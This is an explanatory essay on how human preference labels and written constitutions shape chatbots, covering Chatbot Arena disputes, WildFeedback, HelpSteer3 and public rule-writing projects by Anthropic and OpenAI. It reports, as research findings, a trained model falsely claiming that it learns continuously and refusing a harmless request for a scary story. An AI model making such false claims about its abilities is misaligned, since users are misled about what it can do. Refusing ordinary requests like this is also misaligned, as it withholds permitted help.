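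Choosing the version with the highest score can mislead even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance alone spreads their measured scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 15 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 22 points too high.

Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree about how much testing several versions raises the best score. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their simulation, but elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the scores follow a bell curve, these three figures imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points, so the two sides disagree mainly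 about how widely the scores of different versions vary.

As a test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is a fair objection to calling the scores different, but a company could still publish the higher one.

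Arena's better argument is that a lucky score should fall after a model's release, because Arena keeps collecting votes. It promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena also points out that if one version is better, testing helps the provider find it. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response did not address the incentive to test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

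The researchers and Arena also disagree about whether all providers had the same opportunity. Arena says it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit models if there is capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all providers may test several versions of a model, which suggests that the existing policy was less clear. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because many of them worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

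### Who receives Arena's data?

Arena's visitors also supply companies with useful data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena can record every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9 per cent.

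Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it thought the researchers were claiming. Most of this disagreement is about what "open" means. The researchers' two groups together account for 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

Companies get unequal shares of the data partly because Arena shows some models more often. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This is reasonable for a website that wants people to return, but it also gives the leading companies more data.

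To test how useful Arena data is, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefits on other tasks were limited, so the training seems to have taught the model to do well on Arena's kind of question. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

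Outsiders can study some of this data. Arena says its source code and millions of user interactions are public, according to The Decoder. The data used in *The Leaderboard Illusion* included about 1.9 million public results without prompts and 100,000 public votes with prompts. Researchers who have only the results can check the rankings but can't see why people voted as they did.

### Feedback from ordinary use

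People also give feedback while using a chatbot for their own purposes. Lambert describes applications where users choose the better of two answers, and others where they rate a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some training methods can use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down directly. Users can't tell from a button whether the company will train a model on their feedback or only use it to measure performance.

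Many users never press a feedback button, but they may complain in the conversation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, tried to turn such remarks into training data. They used GPT-4 to search 148,715 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 found one or the other in about 13 per cent of the conversations, and dissatisfaction was about two and a half times as common as satisfaction.

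In one version of the method, the answer the user complained about became the rejected answer. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to match, which became the preferred answer. This version has 20,281 examples. In three other versions, smaller models wrote both answers.

This is only half a preference label, because the user rejected one answer but never saw the new one, which was a model's guess at what they would have liked better. When GPT-4 judged a sample of 500 examples, it chose its own "preferred" answers only a little over 70 per cent of the time, even with the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. The researchers kept all the pairs written by GPT-4 anyway, because the smaller models did worse.

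GPT-4 can also misread what people say. Its judgments about dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.50), though the experts agreed with one another about as much.

A complaint may also be wrong. Suppose the woman with flu gets the warning about paracetamol and types, "Stop fussing, I only asked about my cold." The system could record the warning as the rejected answer and write something more reassuring. Shi and colleagues instructed the models to make the new answers safe, which might prevent this, but only if the model detected the danger.

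Consent is harder to judge when labels come from ordinary chatbot conversations than when they come from a labelling website. OpenAssistant told its volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset. Somebody who types "make it shorter" to a chatbot may not expect the request to affect the answers other people get. A company could explain this when it asks permission to use conversations, and let people share their ratings without their messages.

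Even clear consent covers only the person typing. The brother's prompt describes his sister's quarrel with the family, but she has not consented. Even with her name removed, relatives who know about the missed birthday might recognize her.

### What NVIDIA released

The chip company NVIDIA has published a dataset of human preferences and described in detail how it collected them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons, which anyone may use, including commercially. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of conversations with ChatGPT, and the answers came from 17 other models. More than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions judged the answers.

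Participation was closed. Scale AI found the labellers for general, scientific and coding questions, and the translation company Translated found those for other languages. Labellers needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience in software for coding questions. The labellers agreed that developers could use their work to train models.

NVIDIA also published the guidelines and a breakdown of labellers by country, so readers can check where the labellers for each kind of question came from. Americans made up 57 per cent of the general group but only 25 per cent of the coding group, where India and Egypt together supplied 35 per cent. The paper gives less detail about working conditions, describing Scale's pay as "fair and competitive" without giving any rates.

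The published labels leave out much of the disagreement. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that were closest together and discarded the rest. They also dropped any comparison where those three scores differed by more than two points.

Suppose five people compare advice to ring the sister with advice to wait. Three score the pair −2, favouring ringing, and two score it 2, favouring waiting. The researchers would keep the three matching scores, and the dataset would show unanimous support for ringing. If four people had split evenly, the researchers would have dropped the question. This filtering partly explains the very high agreement that Wang and colleagues report (a weighted kappa of 0.89). It removes careless work, but a reader who wants to know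 what people disagree about also needs the discarded scores.

Some subjects are also missing. Under the guidelines, labellers were to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would have skipped the question about flu powder. Skipping these requests reduces the risk of publishing bad advice, but it leaves outside researchers without examples on subjects where a mistaken preference could do the most harm.

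Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open preference data and collection methods. He also calls the HelpSteer datasets the largest recent releases of human preferences, but a published dataset may be only part of what went into a particular model. A developer could use HelpSteer3 and then add private labels. OpenAssistant came close to meeting Lambert's standard in 2023, when it released models along with its rankings and guidelines, but it built its published reinforcement-learning model on Meta's LLaMA, whose licence barred commercial use.

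The table compares the projects on the three kinds of openness.

| Project | Who could contribute | Published data | Published guidelines and details of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Anyone | Yes | Guidelines, and a survey of 270 contributors |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Yes | Eight task categories |
| Aya | Anyone fluent in a language | Yes | Guidelines, and users' age, gender and country |
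| Arena | Anyone | In part | Rules for testing and showing models |
| WildFeedback | WildChat users, through their conversations | Yes | Instructions given to GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Labellers hired by two vendors | Yes | Guidelines, and labellers' countries |

### Keeping an open collection honest and current

Open participation makes manipulation easier. Suppose a model on Arena has won 1,500 contests and lost 1,500 against equally strong rivals. If its supporters added 150 dishonest votes in its favour, its score would rise by about 17 points, as much as the gap between the two identical copies. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but someone who knows a model's style may still recognise its answers.

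To guard against bad contributions, OpenAssistant gave volunteers points for good work and kept a "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints against them, so that moderators could check what they had submitted. Volunteers and moderators had removed nearly 5 per cent of the messages in a sample of 74,781. Such checks can also remove honest disagreement, because volunteers lost points when others voted their answers down, and this could happen even to a thoughtful answer about the estranged sister if it was unpopular.

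This work is also expensive. Companies donated computing power to OpenAssistant, but the project still needed people to run and moderate the website. Paying a vendor solves some of these problems, but standard contracts often forbid publishing the data, so the buyer has to negotiate the right to do so.

Fresh labels are the hardest to fund because the need for them never ends. HelpSteer3's answers come from models that were popular in August 2024, and labels on them become less useful as models change, as Meta's early labels for Llama 2 did. Arena constantly gets new models and prompts, but its voters compare whichever models the site shows them, so a small team can't rely on it for judgments of its latest version.

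Some labels should stay useful longer than others. A label that penalises an invented reference is less useful once models stop inventing references, but a preference for ringing the sister over waiting may hold for years, whichever model wrote the answers. An open project with little money could therefore keep a fixed set of prompts about lasting disagreements, and have each developer supply new answers and pay for a new round of labels. It would also have to recruit people who don't usually volunteer, because otherwise each round would repeat the preferences of the same young men.

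## Can members of the public write the rules instead of the labels?

Labels go out of date as models change, but a written rule can apply to answers from any later model. Someone who dislikes invented references could write one rule against them instead of rejecting each one. Anthropic made this practical with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method in which a model uses written principles to compare answers. Whoever writes the principles has some of the influence that labellers have in ordinary RLHF.

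### How principles become labels

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts intended to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the retrained model produces two answers to each prompt, and a judging model picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from the list. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then uses it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

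For the woman with flu, the principle might be to choose the reply less likely to harm the user. The judging model should then pick the reply that warns about paracetamol. But even with a good principle, a model without the information about the ingredients could pick the reassuring reply, as an uninformed labeller might.

In the original experiment, AI feedback replaced human labels only on harmlessness. People still gave the labels on helpfulness.

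*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate this approach more easily than RLHF, because anyone can read a list of principles, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. But a reader can't tell from the list how the judging model will interpret the principles. Their level of detail matters too. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave more control over the finer points of behaviour.

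### Who wrote the rules now in use?

Anthropic's current document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to the acknowledgements in its web edition, Amanda Askell wrote most of it, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on what kind of thing Claude is. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text, so models helped write the rules for later models.

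The acknowledgements also name 17 outside commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and two Catholic clergymen, but do not mention a public vote.

Anthropic describes its constitution as a crucial part of training in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The earlier version was a list of one-line principles for picking between answers, but most of the new one explains considerations for the model to weigh, because Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. The document gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Anthropic fears that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person could learn, more broadly, to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

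Many people would probably vote for that rule because it sounds responsible and they don't have to think of the brother, who wants advice about ringing his sister but is given a therapist's phone number. If Anthropic is right about how models generalise, a popular rule can have effects that its supporters didn't want.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft drew on the company's existing documentation, research and experience of designing model behaviour. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public feedback among the influences on later changes, but staff decide on those changes through internal review.

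Chalkidis surveyed developers' documents in 2025 and found that it was often unclear who had the authority to choose a model's objectives. Anthropic's 2026 document at least names its authors.

### What happened to one suggestion

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes this as a way to explore how democratic processes could influence AI development. A 2024 paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues) gives the full account.

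One participant's suggestion, "Never sexually harass", became one of the 75 principles used to train a model, but staff made several choices in the process.

Huang and colleagues first decided who counted as the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's system did not let the researchers match on race. They also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it, because earlier trials without this filter had attracted junk responses. They thought the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people would have heard of ChatGPT than had discussed it in the past month, so the filter may have excluded more of the public than they assumed.

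Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start things off. In all, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per submitted statement.)

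Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They reworded some statements so they could keep them, changing one to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training a model on a new constitution wouldn't enable it to do that.

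Next, the organisers had to decide which statements had enough support. They did not simply count votes. An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of the first group who agreed multiplied by the share of the second group who agreed:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. One that everybody in group A supports, but only 60 per cent of group B, scores 0.60. Given the sizes of the groups, 708 and 386, about 86 per cent of all participants agree in both cases. (The two groups add up to 1,094 people, about 90 more than the reported number of participants.)

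The organisers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until these also contained 95 ideas. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length and density so that the training method would work on both. Two people independently split the public's statements into ideas and then settled their differences. The lowest passing score was 0.723, and the statement on harassment passed.

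A different sample could have changed which statements passed. The surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average, of which perhaps 49 came from the smaller group. If 85 per cent of that group agreed with a statement, the share in a sample of 49 would typically be off by about five percentage points, enough to push a statement with a true score of 0.75 below the cut-off.

Three people then merged statements with much the same meaning, so that no idea would count twice. They kept the statement on harassment separate. Finally, the organisers turned each statement into an instruction for the judging model. The harassment statement became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users".

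The participant wanted a ban, but the final principle only compares answers, so a model applying it would still pick the milder of two harassing ones. The principle also makes users' perceptions the standard, which the participant hadn't mentioned. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in wording can affect whether the principles represent the public's views. They tried to limit the problem by changing the wording as little as possible and having several people merge the statements independently. They also published the data so that others could check their work.

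### How much of the text was the public's?

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and making the model accessible to people with disabilities. More of their principles also encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

Some of the overlap may come from the 21 starting statements. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference, because there were 275 statements by the end and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the starting ones. But at least nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution in recognisable form, including "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". Anthropic's own constitution had inspired five of those nine. This isn't evidence of manipulation, because participants voted for the statements and might have suggested the same ideas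 unprompted, but it does mean that the public didn't arrive at half of Anthropic's ideas entirely independently.

The voters also rejected some of the starting statements. The public constitution has nothing like Anthropic's principle against offering medical advice, although the organisers had proposed a statement against acting as an official professional adviser. This could matter to the woman with flu, because a judging model that applies Anthropic's principle strictly might penalise the warning she needs.

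*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly answers this by blocking statements that one of the two groups mostly rejects, but it doesn't protect a smaller minority. A statement opposed by 5 per cent of group A and supported by everybody else would still score 0.95.

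### Did the public's rules change the model?

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the Standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human labels on helpfulness, so paid labellers still influenced the "public" model.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
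| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people judged it (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as people judged it (Elo points) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The models were about equally capable and equally helpful. The Standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant, which means that people would choose it about 53 per cent of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "Harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats higher scores as better.) Paid workers from the vendor Surge AI, not the participants who had written the rules, judged helpfulness and harmlessness.

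The models differed most clearly on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability, which fits the public's principle on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. They also note that other researchers have criticised tests like this.

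Public input did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model matched the answers of every political group less closely than the Standard model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality.

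The public model's answers sometimes followed the new principles closely. It explained why the moon landings were real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The public model also refused a request for a scary story about death, presumably because one principle, which sounded harmless to voters, favours the "least scary" response.

Another principle rewarded responses that show learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The Standard model said its knowledge was fixed by its initial training, which is closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues present the first answer as a sign that the model had adopted the principle. It also suggests that a principle can train a model to claim an ability it lacks. The moderators had removed a suggestion that the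 AI should keep up with current events, because a constitution can't give a model new information. They could have removed the principle about learning from mistakes for a similar reason.

*C3AI* says that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Huang and colleagues say that their own tests did not investigate this either, and they describe their examples as preliminary evidence.

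The research model was not a product, but Anthropic used one of its principles in Claude 3. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that it had taken from this project.

### Agreement on principles, disagreement on cases

Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (votes for and against are equal). The median statement scored 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85 per cent agreed, 10 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. The researchers conclude that public participation could transcend partisan divides.

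That may be too hopeful, because the statements were easy to agree with, such as that a chatbot should be respectful. When the organisers offered two conflicting statements, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty first, neither got enough support from both groups. The method therefore leaves out the disagreements that the public most needs a way to settle.

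Public principles can conflict, as the brother's question shows. One favours the response that most "inspires robust peaceful dialogue", which suggests ringing his sister. Another favours the response that most respects personal boundaries, which suggests waiting. A voter could support both without noticing the conflict. During training, the preferred advice would depend on which principle the judging model happened to draw.

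Every principle also has the same chance of selection, about one in 75, so the principle on sexual harassment counts as much as one favouring the "more convenient" response. The organisers merged duplicates because people who suggest the same thing may not have seen each other's statements. Merging removed one possible guide to importance, since an idea that 20 people suggest separately may matter more than one that a single person suggests. The organisers considered giving better-supported principles more weight, but chose equal weights to keep the comparison with Anthropic's constitution simple.

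Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the issues with one another, both of which later projects tried.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

In May 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* programme offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams with ideas for involving the public in decisions about how AI should behave. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that participants' views had sometimes changed quickly, and that reaching a consensus was in tension with representing a range of opinions. The company then set up its own team to continue the work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model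 Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the team's main public study, recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI showed them prompts on subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec or write principles. Each prompt came with four answers, three of them written to reflect different views. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. Each participant did this for five to 20 prompts.

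This is less vague than voting on principles, because a person who ranks four replies to the brother has to decide between ringing and waiting. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so its participants, unlike Anthropic's, couldn't raise a subject the company had overlooked.

OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with rankings a model produced by applying the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the model, the two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

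The 80 per cent figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which participants agreed with one another. It also may not show that people agree with the Model Spec. OpenAI had already trained the judging model on human preference data, so the model might have matched people's choices even without the document. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI could estimate the effect by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec.

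OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept the changes that brought its own rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed. From one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response if there were far more participants.

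OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified loose wording where participants wanted what the Model Spec already intended, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change the highest-level rules, which users can't override, so the public had the least influence over them.

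OpenAI's reasons for caution concerned effects that participants couldn't see in a single conversation. People may reasonably want a chatbot to write a persuasive political message for them, but the company also has to consider a campaign ordering millions of messages, each tailored to one voter. Participants likewise judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. These are good reasons not to turn rankings directly into rules, but a company could give them for rejecting almost any change it disliked, and participants had no chance to reply.

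OpenAI acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It did not ask participants afterwards whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it says that a process with so many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy. It published the responses so that other researchers can reach their own conclusions.

### Two projects that started with people's reasons

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project built around group discussions with people from four historically underrepresented communities in the United States. Participants talked about answers from language models, said what concerned them, and helped develop rules. Someone who only senses that an answer is wrong can work out why by talking it over, which voting on Polis doesn't allow.

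A few discussions can reveal a concern that a survey would miss, but they can't show how many people share it or settle what should happen when two communities want different rules. Bergman and colleagues tested a way to bring out people's views, and they did not train a model on the results.

The moral graph came from one of the teams OpenAI had funded. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans about three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what a good adviser should pay attention to and turned the answers into a short description of a value. Participants did this instead of voting on what the model should say.

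Other participants then saw pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser about that kind of situation. Each judgment is an arrow from one value to another, and together the arrows form the graph. The values at the top are those that many people consider wiser than others.

In the brother's case, one value might be keeping the family together and another leaving the sister free to decide when she is ready. If most people thought somebody who moved from the first value to the second had learned something, the second would rank higher. The method isn't an ordinary vote, because the second could rank higher even if more people had started with the first.

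Klingefjord and colleagues report that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these people experts. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't win. These results are encouraging on a subject as divisive as abortion, but participants were judging the process and the graph, not answers from a model trained on it. The interviewing chatbot could also have steered people towards similar wording, which would make their values look more compatible than they were.

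### Religious leaders and other advisers in 2026

More recently, Anthropic has consulted chosen groups instead of a sample of the public. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes several months of dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such people have often thought hard about family duty, for example, and can explain why the brother should ring according to a particular tradition. But a scholar of a religion may hold different views from most of its followers, so these discussions can't replace asking the public.

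The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that she worries about the religious tone of Silicon Valley. She thinks it can encourage a tribal mentality that is hard to reason with, and give leaders more power to inspire obedience. She objects more to religious language around AI than to asking believers for advice. Anthropic calls the dialogues a first round and plans to include a broader range of people.

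### Who asked, who answered and what changed

The four projects that set out to collect values or rules from ordinary people differ in how much control they gave participants.

| Project | Who set the questions | Who took part | Did they deliberate? | Did a deployed model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after 21 statements from staff | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | No, they voted separately | One principle went into Claude 3's constitution |
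| OpenAI's collective alignment study | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, they ranked answers separately | OpenAI announced changes to the Model Spec |
| STELA | Researchers chose the answers to discuss | Four underrepresented communities in the US | Yes, in groups | None reported |
| Moral graph | Researchers chose three prompts | 500 Americans | Partly, through an interview and by judging others' values | None reported |

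The Anthropic and OpenAI projects had some effect on the companies' product rules, but neither let participants discuss anything. STELA and the moral graph let people explain their reasons more fully, but neither reported a change to a deployed model. A developer could combine these approaches by letting a large group suggest subjects, having smaller groups discuss real answers on those subjects, and asking the large group to vote on the resulting rules.

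It could also show participants the final wording and some answers from the retrained model. The person who wrote "Never sexually harass" could then say whether they meant picking the less offensive of two answers, and the voters who wanted a chatbot to learn from its mistakes could see the retrained model claim an ability it doesn't have.

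## Who should have the final say over what counts as a preferred answer?

Participants who see a retrained model can point out that a rule has gone wrong, but the company can still keep the rule. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, staff decided which of the public's suggestions to use. Whether staff should have made that decision depends partly on what role labellers and participants are meant to have.

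*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles labellers could have. In the extension model, labellers choose as the designers would if the designers had time to judge every answer. In the evidence model, labellers tell the designers something they don't know about the world or a community's opinions. In the authority model, labellers belong to a group with a right to decide, so the designers have reason to follow the group's choice even if they disagree with it.

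### Recruiting for a question about assisted dying

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father is terminally ill and wants an assisted death, and asks whether it would be wrong to support him. Answer A says she should support him because the decision is his. Answer B explains the main moral arguments on both sides and leaves the judgement to her. Both describe the law where she lives. The table applies Coyne's roles to this case. It has two rows for evidence because facts and opinions need different labellers.

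| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do if labellers split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose choices match the designers' | Which answer best fits company policy? | Treat the minority as mistaken, or overrule the majority if the designers disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Lawyers | Given what you know, which answer describes the law correctly? | Usually go with the majority |
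| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which answer would most people here find acceptable? | Record the split as 60 per cent |
| Authority | A representative group chosen by lot | Which answer should the chatbot give? | Apply a fair decision rule, such as majority vote |

The roles also call for different quality checks. Testing labellers against the designers' own answers makes sense only when the labellers' job is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases. High agreement between labellers is a good sign in that role and when they judge facts, because in both cases there is an answer for them to agree on. But a developer that wants to measure public opinion, or let the public decide, should expect labellers to disagree about assisted dying.

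Coyne doesn't think a lone labeller has any authority over a chatbot. He thinks a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow their decisions. One objection is that labellers answer to the company, so they can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise the government itself. The comparison works better for a citizens' panel than for contracted labellers, whose accounts a platform may be able to close without notice.

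Some of Coyne's own examples may not meet these conditions. He counts "Jury Learning" as a case of authority, but in that system a moderator picks the jury and can change it after seeing the verdict.

### Mixing the roles

A project can defeat itself if it uses labellers to extend the researchers' judgment while claiming to give them authority. Suppose a company draws a panel by lot, and most of its members prefer answer A. The company then uses an agreement test to remove those members because the researchers prefer B, and announces that a public panel chose B. Coyne calls this kind of false description misattribution, and warns that it can make a company seem less responsible for its model than it is.

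Coyne thinks InstructGPT's guidelines left it unclear whose standards labellers should apply. Faced with the daughter's question, one labeller might follow her conscience, another might guess what OpenAI wanted, and another might consider what would offend most people. The reward model would then learn from a mix of standards. Coyne suspects this partly explains why labellers often disagree, but he has not tested it.

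Evidence and authority can go together. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because the selection was fair. Extension and evidence are also compatible if the designers want whatever the community thinks. Coyne therefore seems harsh when he faults OpenAI for testing candidates' agreement with its researchers while also asking which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. The researchers may have wanted the labels to reflect that knowledge.

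Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and collecting labels for each one separately. For the daughter's question, the company could choose the tone, lawyers could check the law, and a representative sample could say whether the phrase "assisted suicide" is offensive. A public body would decide whether the chatbot should take a side. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each part counts when, for example, the most accurate wording is also the most upsetting.

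### The democratic argument

Why should the public decide whether the chatbot takes a side? Coyne allows that extension can also be appropriate when reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. The case for involving the public has three premises:

1. Chatbots affect many people, including some who don't use them.
2. People affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it.
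3. Labelling and rule-writing are where people can exercise that say.

If all three are true, developers should share these tasks with the public. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument succeeds. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that calls for broader participation rest on weak grounds. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions.

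The first premise is hard to deny, but some effects matter more than others. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that the refusal isn't coercive if the user can easily buy meat elsewhere, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. It might be coercive if people could hardly shop without that assistant. The daughter can ask another chatbot, a doctor or a priest, so she seems closer to the supermarket's customer.

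However, choosing another product helps only if the products differ. Nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular values, so a religious user might switch and get much the same answer. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, add that switching is difficult when a chatbot is built into a device or service. The father can't switch, because he isn't using the chatbot.

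The second premise is too strong, because being affected by something doesn't always entitle people to a say in it. A novel about assisted dying may affect its readers deeply, but they have no right to vote on the ending. Ovadya and colleagues suggest a narrower test, in which the case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. A widely used chatbot's policy on a live political question could pass this test, but a decision about how often it uses exclamation marks probably wouldn't.

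Steingrüber and Baum argue that disagreement strengthens the public's claim to decide. If a company could prove that an answer was right, the proof would justify imposing it. Since nobody can, the company needs another justification, and a fair public procedure might provide one.

Experts might supply one too, by using a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. Suppose a panel of ethicists puts the chance that people may choose an assisted death at 60 per cent, and the chance that helping them is gravely wrong at 40 per cent. They give answer A a value of 5 if the permissive view is right and −20 if it is wrong. They give B, the neutral answer, 2 and −2. The expected values are

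A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5

B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4

The rule favours B even though the panel leans towards the permissive view. But if the −20 were −5, A would win by 1 to 0.4, so whoever sets the values largely makes the decision.

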